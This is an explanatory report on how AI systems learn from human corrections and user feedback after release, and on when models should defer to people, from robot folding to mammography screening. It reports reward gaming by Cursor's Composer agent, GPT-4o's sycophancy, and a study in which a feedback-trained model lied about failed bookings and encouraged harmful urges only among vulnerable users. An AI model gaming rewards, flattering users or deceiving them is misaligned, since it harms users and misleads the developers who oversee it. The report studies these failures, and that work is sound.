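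*Data collected with RECAP and its results. The varied-laundry result is for button-up shirts.*

In box assembly, the number of finished boxes per hour fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. Most of the remaining failures came from running out of time.

Amin and colleagues left corrections out of the T-shirt experiment because the robot was approaching the speed of their expert operator, who then found it hard to make useful ones. People still supplied the original demonstrations and marked the outcomes. Success passed 90% in the first round, and the second round mainly made the robot faster.

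Reinforcement learning can make a robot faster at a task than the people who demonstrated it. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a robot practised inserting an Ethernet plug for 15 minutes of robot time, spread over two hours. Its median attempt then took 66 steps, compared with 146 for operators steering the arm and 228 for the model before practice. Half of the robot's attempts were faster than any of the human demonstrations.

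It is harder to tell how much the corrections contributed on the other tasks, because Amin and colleagues report no version with solo practice but no corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, they report that a version trained on demonstrations and corrections, without solo practice, did worse than the full method. But they also say that the practice rounds for this task had no corrections, so it is unclear which corrections that version used.

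In another experiment, Amin and colleagues trained the robot to stop folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down, and it then succeeded 97% of the time. According to the July paper, the robot learned entirely from its own attempts, but the preprint lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment. The result therefore shows that RECAP can remove a specific fault, but not whether it can do so without corrections.

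The learning method also matters. When the researchers applied two established reinforcement-learning methods to the T-shirt data, neither came close to RECAP's folding rate. Hours of human help are therefore a poor guide to its benefit unless the training method is the same.

Amin and colleagues collected practice data in the setting where each robot was to work and tested the policies there too. That may be enough for a factory that wants boxes from one workstation, but the test doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to another factory.

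The long demonstrations show how long the robots can keep working. One robot made espresso drinks continuously for 13 hours, according to the paper, but on the company's web page Amin and colleagues give the hours as 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, which is 18 hours. Another robot assembled and labelled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory without interruption. That run could still have included failures, since a 90% success rate would mean about six in 59 boxes on average. Long runs also test how robots cope with their own earlier errors, which separate trials miss. *Habilis-β* (2026) points out that robot tests usually start each attempt from a carefully prepared position, whereas in continuous work small errors accumulate and change where the next attempt starts. A count of spoiled drinks over the 13 hours would have measured this directly.

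### Robots at work in laundromats and warehouses

Weave's test in the San Francisco laundromat, the best comparison from a working site, did not use reinforcement learning. According to Weave's account for Physical Intelligence, both versions of the folding model had supervised fine-tuning, but the version whose earlier, general training included Weave's data needed half as many interventions. This is evidence that including data from a robot's own line of work in general training helps, but not evidence for RECAP or for corrections in particular.

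Ultra's packing robots also used models with supervised fine-tuning. The company reports that a newer model raised the success rate and that adding Ultra's data to the general training raised the number of items packed per hour. Ultra doesn't define the figure of 96.4% autonomy over a full shift, which makes it harder to interpret. If it is a share of time, as in Weave's charts, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That could mean a hundred ten-second rescues or a few long ones, which would place very different demands on the remote staff. If it is a share of items, about one in 28 needed help.

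The Warsaw company Nomagic controls robots in live warehouses with a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The first site to use the model belongs to the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron. Nomagic told Fortune (2026) that it aimed the model at the most common of the unusual situations in which its robots got stuck and called for help, and that calls caused by the robot fell by about half. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the claim, but neither account describes how Nomagic measured the fall. The fall also coincided with the introduction of a new kind of model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of human corrections.

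Several companies want their robots to learn continuously from such work. Nomagic says its platform already does, but gives no figures for the effect. Nomagic's chief scientist, Wulfmeier, argues in *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence* that data from working robots could be for robotics what the internet was for language models, but that most of it is thrown away. Ultra learns across its fleet in batches, using interventions to train the next version of its model. Geek+, a maker of warehouse robots, plans warehouses that run around the clock and improve from their own operations. In *机器人干活，AI当厂长！这家巨头要造下一代自主智能仓*, 梦瑶 (2026) reports that Geek+'s pilot at a Schneider Electric site in Shanghai picked items at twice human efficiency with more than 99.99% accuracy, but does not report how often people stepped in.

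Sharing what one robot learns could spread a correction, good or bad, to hundreds of others overnight. A fleet also makes a controlled comparison practical. A company could train one version on demonstrations and solo practice, and another on the same data plus corrections, then randomly assign incoming work to the two versions. For a fair comparison, the first version should get extra demonstrations that take as much operator time as the corrections did. The remote staff shouldn't know which version they are watching, because someone who trusts one version more may wait longer before stepping in.

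Such a trial would separate the effect of corrections from the effects of practice, easier work or a newer model, but it would have to be large. Detecting the difference between a version that fails on 10% of garments and one that fails on 5%, with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 430 garments per version if failures are independent. Detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% takes about 4,700 per version.

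## Learning from users after release

Robot companies pay operators to watch for mistakes, whereas people who use a chatbot or a code editor give feedback incidentally while trying to get something done. Their feedback is cheap and plentiful, and because it comes from real use, it could cover cases that laboratory training misses. But it mostly reflects whether users were pleased, and users can be pleased with a wrong answer.

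Some of these signals are explicit, such as a thumbs up or a written report. Others are implicit, such as accepting a suggestion, editing it, asking again or giving up.

| Signal | How it can become training data | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, heart | A label of 1 or 0, which a reward model learns to predict | Most messages, because few people rate anything |
| Written report | A description of the fault, from which someone can write a better answer | Faults the user didn't notice; users who can't find the form |
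| Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | A reward for having shown it | Errors that appear later |
| Keeping or changing the output | A reward for the parts that survive | Errors nobody has found yet |
| Rephrasing or complaining | A better answer, or a lower probability for the words that caused the complaint | Users who give up without a word |
| Leaving, or returning the next day | One rough label for the whole visit | Which answer was responsible |

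Users rarely rate replies explicitly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions in Meta's AI chatbot, which users give to about one message in a thousand. The hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave them when saying goodbye. The researchers collected a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Every reply without one counted as 0, so a correct answer that someone used without reacting to it had the same label as a wrong one.

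Rated conversations also differ from ordinary ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 rated exchanges with Anthropic's Claude and warn that this sample may over-represent problematic exchanges. Implicit signals cover more people, but frequent users supply more of them. For example, someone who programs all day accepts and rejects far more suggestions than someone who opens the editor once a week.

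### Accepted and rejected code

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company behind Cursor trains the feature on users' decisions.

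Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In the post's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, then

expected reward = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gives an average reward of 0.15, and showing one with a 10% chance gives −0.15. The average reward is positive only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, with the threshold set at 25%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

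Cursor uses a form of reinforcement learning that needs users' decisions about the current model's suggestions, so each update makes the earlier decisions out of date. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects users' responses and trains again, repeating this cycle every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but saw fewer bad ones. For example, if users had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 700, they would now see 790, accept 303 and reject 487, which is 30% fewer rejections.

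The acceptance rate alone is a poor target, because a model can raise it by showing only the safest suggestions. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* notes that most marketing for such tools has focused on this rate, and instead reports 25% to 75% more accepted code. Neither measure shows whether the code worked, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how much of the accepted code users later deleted or repaired.

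### From single edits to whole tasks

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each new version must pass a set of tests before release. They measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B testing, which gives different users different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

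An edit that the user keeps is better evidence than a key press, since the user has had time to run the code. But the new version was also 10.3% faster, and the speed alone may have made some users happier. The post gives no sample sizes.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores during training. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. In response, Cursor counted broken calls as failures and changed the reward for edits.

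Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in real use than in a simulator, because users who need the work done will object. But users can object only if they notice, and the company found the drop in edits through its own monitoring.

Users usually respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Cursor expects future agents to work for several hours between responses, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would judge a complete result. Learning from use supplements other training. For example, Composer 2.5 went through reinforcement learning in a simulated setting, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

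### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

On 29 April, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT's training combines many reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, changed the model's memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

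A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 3 points higher on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings have 20% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall (−0.8 + 0.6). If they have 30%, it scores 0.2 points higher (−0.7 + 0.9).

OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. The hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and although the company had discussed that risk for some time, its release process had no test for it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the experts' unease and released the update.

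The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on similar evidence. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised several changes:

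- Problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality can block a release, even when A/B results look good.
- The release process will include tests for sycophancy.
- Expert testers' impressions will carry more weight.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

These were plans, so the accounts contain no evidence that they work. OpenAI also didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. It says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, so we don't know how much the feedback contributed.

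### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of user approval. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on predicted heart reactions from users. They then randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
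|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in live use, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

*The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model, trained on expert judgements.*

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, and the most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version. The paper's introduction says the model kept its helpfulness and safety, but the version with 28% more hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

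This is a controlled comparison in a released product, which is rare for any kind of human input. It shows that training on users' approval increased that approval, but it provides no evidence that the answers became more reliable. The researchers also found their heart model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

The GPT-4o update flattered people widely enough for OpenAI to notice within days. A model that misbehaved with only a few users would be harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval could produce such a model. They started with a small safety-trained Llama 3 model, let it talk to users simulated by language models, trained it on the conversations with especially high or low ratings, and repeated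 the process.

In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The user tended to give the model a bad rating if it reported the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

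The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting easy to sway. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible, and encouraged the harmful behaviour only with them.

A simple calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while among the susceptible 2% the figures are 30% and 90%. Giving everyone sound advice gets 79.0% approval, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 11.6%. Giving harmful encouragement to the susceptible 2% and sound advice to everyone else gets 80.2%, so a company that tracked only average approval would see this as an improvement.

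The safeguards had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the model switched from lying about the booking to steering users away from it, which is harder to detect.

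The researchers programmed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study does not measure how many real users would do the same. It does show that a model trained this way can learn to find and exploit a small group of such users, if any exist. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

### Learning from what users write next

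A reply such as "that's the wrong date" contains more information than a thumbs down, but researchers disagree about how useful such replies are for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand. In the later turns, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Praise could be misleading because, on a site where people compare models, it often came from users who had got a model to break its safety rules and wanted more.

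Even finding the feedback is hard. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to search whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about two in five of the messages it flagged contained none. The conversations also come from particular groups. Users of the comparison site mostly came to test models, while users in the second collection, WildChat, got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats.

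Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once with only the original request. They fine-tuned small models on each set of rewrites. With the WildChat data, including the complaints raised one model's score on a test of 80 short questions from 6.38 to 6.86. On a test with longer and more complex requests, it lowered the model's score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 the model scored before any of this training. Requests in the harder test are usually clear already, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

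Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful but that the usual evaluations miss the benefit. They took 500 good answers and made four faulty versions of each, with a different kind of error in each version. They then asked two models to improve these 2,000 faulty answers, with and without simulated feedback. The stronger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. The weaker one fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. For the cases in which the stronger model fixed the error only with feedback, they had another AI model compare the two revisions. It preferred the corrected revision in just 54.6% of those cases.

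With real users' replies, the stronger model's rate rose from 70% to 89%, but this result is less certain. The AI judge checked whether each revision addressed the user's feedback, and only one of the two models' revisions had used that feedback. The judge's verdicts also agreed only weakly with human annotators' verdicts. The study tests revising one answer, not training the model, so it doesn't show that the next user would get a better answer.

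Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do train on the replies, and they need no separate judge. Their method asks how the model's own answer would have changed if it had known what the user would write next. For each token in the original answer,

advantage = log(probability given the request and the user's reply) − log(probability given the request alone).

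Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of one of the extra words from 60% to 6%, that word's advantage is log 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities stay almost the same, so the model learns little.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 real conversations raised all five of its benchmark scores by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The researchers had chosen conversations rich in feedback. When they selected conversations at random, the gains were smaller and the score on hard maths and coding questions fell slightly. The method cannot distinguish good corrections from bad ones. If a user wrongly disputes a correct answer and the model changes it, training makes the correct answer less likely.

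### When approval is evidence of reliability

Approval says something about correctness only if users approve of right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose that 80% of a system's answers are right:

| User | Approves of right answers | Approves of wrong answers | Share of approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can check at once | 90% | 10% | 97% |
| Cannot check | 70% | 70% | 80% |
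| Finds the wrong answers more pleasing | 60% | 80% | 75% |

The second user's approval doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so training on it can improve only things like tone. Training on the third user's approval favours errors.

Code completion is closest to the first case, because the programmer usually knows what the next line should do and can see whether the suggestion matches. But a quick look won't reveal every bug. In the study by Wen and colleagues, students who had ten minutes to check each program still approved many incorrect ones.

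Personal advice can resemble the third case. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. These conflicts have no agreed right answer, so the study can't count errors. But a related experiment used written scenarios in which a crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the flattering answers had the same effects. The version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people and the same drop in willingness to make amends.

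Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude confirmed a persecution story or scripted a message to a partner. Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion. The comparison is observational, and severe cases are rare, with the most common kind occurring in fewer than one in 1,000 of the ordinary conversations studied. The risk was concentrated in areas such as relationships and health, where people often cannot check the advice. Some users wrote that they regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, but ratings given on the spot miss regret that comes later.

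The same delay affects health questions and long tasks. A patient may welcome false reassurance and learn the truth months later. A user who sees only an agent's final report can't rate a hidden step that failed, as in the simulated bookings.

### Better ways to ask

One proposal is to improve the feedback form. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a study with eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 AI products that ask users for feedback and found that the forms were often hard to find, used unclear terms and offered users little benefit. They designed a new tool and tried it with 13 eBay buyers and sellers. A test of that size can reveal confusing buttons, but it can't show whether the feedback makes a model more reliable. On that question, they cite a 2023 experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which feedback on particular parts of a system improved learning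 more than feedback on the whole output, and combining several kinds worked best.

Developers could also separate feedback about mistakes from feedback about personal taste. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction helps that user but shouldn't make every future recipe vegan. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real feedback this way, it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone. A human reviewer checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with 86% of them.

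Developers can also wait before measuring satisfaction, as OpenAI said it would after the GPT-4o update. At Meta, new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But using return visits as a signal can reward flattery, just as using hearts can, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to go back to the flattering chatbot. A delayed signal helps more if it records a result, such as whether an edit is still in the code.

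Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, so that a needless goodbye would get no reward. They haven't tested this, and it would work only as well as the helpfulness model detects wrong answers.

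## When a model should hand a case to a person

User feedback arrives after a model has answered. A model could hand a case to a person before answering if its own answer is likely to be wrong. But this takes the person's time, and the person can be wrong too, so the decision to hand over a case has to account for both.

### The deferral rule

Suppose an error costs 100, in whatever unit matters, a person gets 5% of cases wrong, and asking costs 2. If the model acts alone and has a probability *p* of being wrong, the expected loss is 100*p*. If it hands the case over, the expected loss is 100 × 0.05 + 2 = 7. The model should therefore hand over any case on which its chance of error is above 7%. In general,

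hand over when *p* > person's error rate + (cost of asking / cost of an error).

The threshold falls as errors become more expensive, but never below the person's own error rate. It is 25% if an error costs 10 and 5.2% if an error costs 1,000.

The rule depends on the true probability of error, but the system has only an estimate. Suppose the model reports a 4% chance of error on a group of cases and the true rate is 12%. Because 4% is below the threshold, the model acts, and each case costs 12 on average instead of 7. Over 1,000 such cases, it makes 120 errors where a person would have made 50. The opposite mistake does less damage here. If the model reports 12% when the true rate is 4%, it hands cases to a person unnecessarily, and each case costs 7 instead of 4.

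### Coverage and risk

Developers can use a coverage-risk curve to compare thresholds. Coverage is the share of cases the model handles itself, and risk is its error rate on those cases. To draw the curve, a developer sorts test cases by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest, and calculates the risk at every cut-off. If the model's confidence is informative, risk falls as coverage falls.

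Suppose 1,000 cases fall into four groups, ordered by the model's confidence. The model is wrong on 1% of the 600 cases it is most confident about, 5% of the next 200, 10% of the next 100 and 40% of the last 100. The person and the costs are the same as before.

| Cases the model keeps | Coverage | Risk | Errors by model and person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 6.6% | 66 | 6,600 |
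| First three groups | 90% | 2.9% | 31 | 3,300 |
| First two groups | 80% | 2.0% | 26 | 3,000 |
| First group | 60% | 1.0% | 26 | 3,400 |
| None | 0% | – | 50 | 7,000 |

The cheapest option is for the model to keep the first two groups and hand the third to a person, as the 7% threshold implies. The risk figure alone could mislead a developer, because it is an average over every case the model keeps. At 90% coverage the risk is only 2.9%, even though the model gets 10% of the third group wrong.

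Sometimes a model needs to hand very few cases to a person. In *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* (2017), a system that answered only when it was confident could label 99.3% of the pictures while matching the 96.6% accuracy of teams of volunteers.

### Learning where the person is weak

The person in these examples gets 5% of every kind of case wrong, but real people find some cases harder than others. If a radiologist misreads 20% of blurred images, the threshold for handing them over rises to 22%, and a model that gets 15% of them wrong should handle them itself.

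Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed a way to learn this from data. Older methods gave deferral a fixed cost and ignored who would receive the case. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of answers the model can choose from, and train it on cases for which they have both the correct answer and the expert's answer. The loss for one case is

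loss = −log P(correct answer) − *k* log P(defer),

where *k* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if the expert was wrong. The model therefore gets credit for deferring only on the kinds of case that the expert tends to get right.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the probability the model gives each answer becomes proportional to that answer's chance of being correct, and the probability it gives "defer" becomes proportional to the expert's chance of being correct. Suppose the best answer is 90% likely to be correct and the expert is right 95% of the time on such cases. "Defer" then gets 0.95/1.95 = 49% and the best answer gets 46%, so the model hands the case over. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, "defer" gets 38% and the best answer gets 56%, so the model answers. This matches the deferral rule when there is no penalty for asking the expert, and the method can also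 include a penalty.

Training a model to label cases and to decide which ones to hand over in a single process helps most when the model is small or has little data, because it can concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong. In one test on small photographs, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an annotator from real people's labels. The annotator alone was right 95.2% of the time. With joint training, the model labelled 52% of the photographs itself with 99.2% accuracy, and the model and annotator together reached 96.3%. A rival method trained the classifier separately and then compared its confidence with an estimate of the annotator's. Its model labelled 79% of the photographs itself, but the combined accuracy was 95.1%, no better than the annotator's alone.

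Handing cases to a good expert does not guarantee a fair result. In a test on offensive tweets, the simulated moderator was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets 23 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. When the rival method chose which tweets to hand to the moderator, the gap grew to 45 points.

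These experts were all simulated, and a hospital or a moderation team would first have to collect its own experts' decisions on cases with known answers. Experts also differ and get busy, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later work on choosing among several experts, controlling their workload and coping with data that change over time. Asking for help also causes longer delays when requests queue, as they can in a fleet of driverless vehicles.

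### A robot that asks which bowl

A robot in a kitchen hears "place the bowl in the microwave", and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, handled such cases with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

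1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a probability.
3. The program removes every option below a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from 400 example situations in which someone has marked the right option. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the language model gave to the right option. For a target of 85%, the basic method sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 341st, because 0.85 × 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.8, the cut-off is 1 − 0.8, or 20%. The robot then asks a person for help when the plastic bowl has 55% and the metal bowl 30%, because both are above the cut-off, but acts when the plastic bowl has 90%.

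If a new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 places when all the scores are ranked together. The right option therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of passing the cut-off. If the person always picks the right option when it is offered, the robot chooses correctly in at least 85% of new situations. Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly more cautious, to be 99% sure the guarantee holds for the particular examples they collected. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by the step at which the language model gave the right action its lowest probability.

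The guarantee doesn't require the language model's probabilities to be accurate, but the robot has to ask for help more often if they are inaccurate. In the kitchen scenarios, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases when KnowNo used Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% when it used GPT-3.5. The share of correct plans was the same with both models.

With a target of 85%, the kitchen robot chose a correct plan in 87% of cases, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It completed fewer tasks, 76% with help and 51% without, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and not whether the gripper holds on to the bowl. These results directly compare performance with and without human help, but they come from a staged test with a cooperative helper. Another robot, which sorted toy food over several steps, asked for help at least once in 92% of attempts.

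The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, when the robot meets a different mix of cases from the examples used to set the cut-off. Suppose 80% of the example instructions are clear and 20% are vague, and that the cut-off keeps the right option in 95% of clear cases and 45% of vague ones. The average is 85%, which meets the guarantee. In a household where half the instructions are vague, it drops to 70%. The robot keeps using the old cut-off, and nothing in the procedure shows that the guarantee has failed. Restoring it takes new labelled examples from that household. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 examples for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

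The helper's mistakes also lower the success rate. If the robot asks for help in 67% of cases and the helper answers 5% of those questions wrongly, about three more cases in a hundred fail.

### CoDoC: a test on old X-rays

A hospital usually can't retrain the diagnostic software it buys. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a system that leaves the software unchanged. It needs the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases. From these it estimates whether the software or the clinician is more often right at each level of the score. Typically it accepts the software's answer when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a clinician.

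The main test of CoDoC, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK. Two people read each mammogram there, and a third may settle disagreements. In the preprint, CoDoC found slightly more of the cancers than this process did (68.3% against 67.6%) and correctly cleared more of the healthy women (96.9% against 96.1%). It also cut human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The researchers report 25% fewer false positives, though the clearance rates imply a reduction closer to 20%.

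CoDoC also adapted to new patients. The same diagnostic software was less accurate on a US population it had not trained on. After the researchers fitted CoDoC to local cases, the software and radiologists together did better than either alone, with 55% fewer human readings. But among UK women over 70, the software wrongly flagged many more healthy women than the readers did, and CoDoC made up only part of the difference.

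Deferral did not always help. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems for tuberculosis screening. For the other two, which were the most accurate, deferral gained almost nothing, even when the researchers gave the rule an unfair advantage by fitting it to the test cases and allowing up to ten separate score ranges for handing over. Handing over a case improves the result only when the person is right and the model is wrong, so a deferral rule works only if the model's score helps to pick out those cases.

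Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) state in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that they used only historical data and did no research in clinics. The radiologists had read these mammograms as routine work, without knowing which ones CoDoC would later send to them. Radiologists who receive only the doubtful cases might read them differently, and historical data cannot show whether they would.

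### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial tested a handover rule on women attending ordinary breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

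The AI never cleared a woman by itself. Its score determined only whether to ask a second person. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the AI marked suspicious areas. They were told to look at those marks after their own reading. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues show in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* why a second reading is more useful at high scores. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, screening found 6 cancers in the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000 women. It found one cancer per 212 women with scores of 8 or 9, and one per 14 women with a score of 10.

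*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

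| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
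| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Lång and colleagues estimate that the readings saved among the first 80,000 women would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months.

The result for interval cancers is less certain. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it passed that test. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

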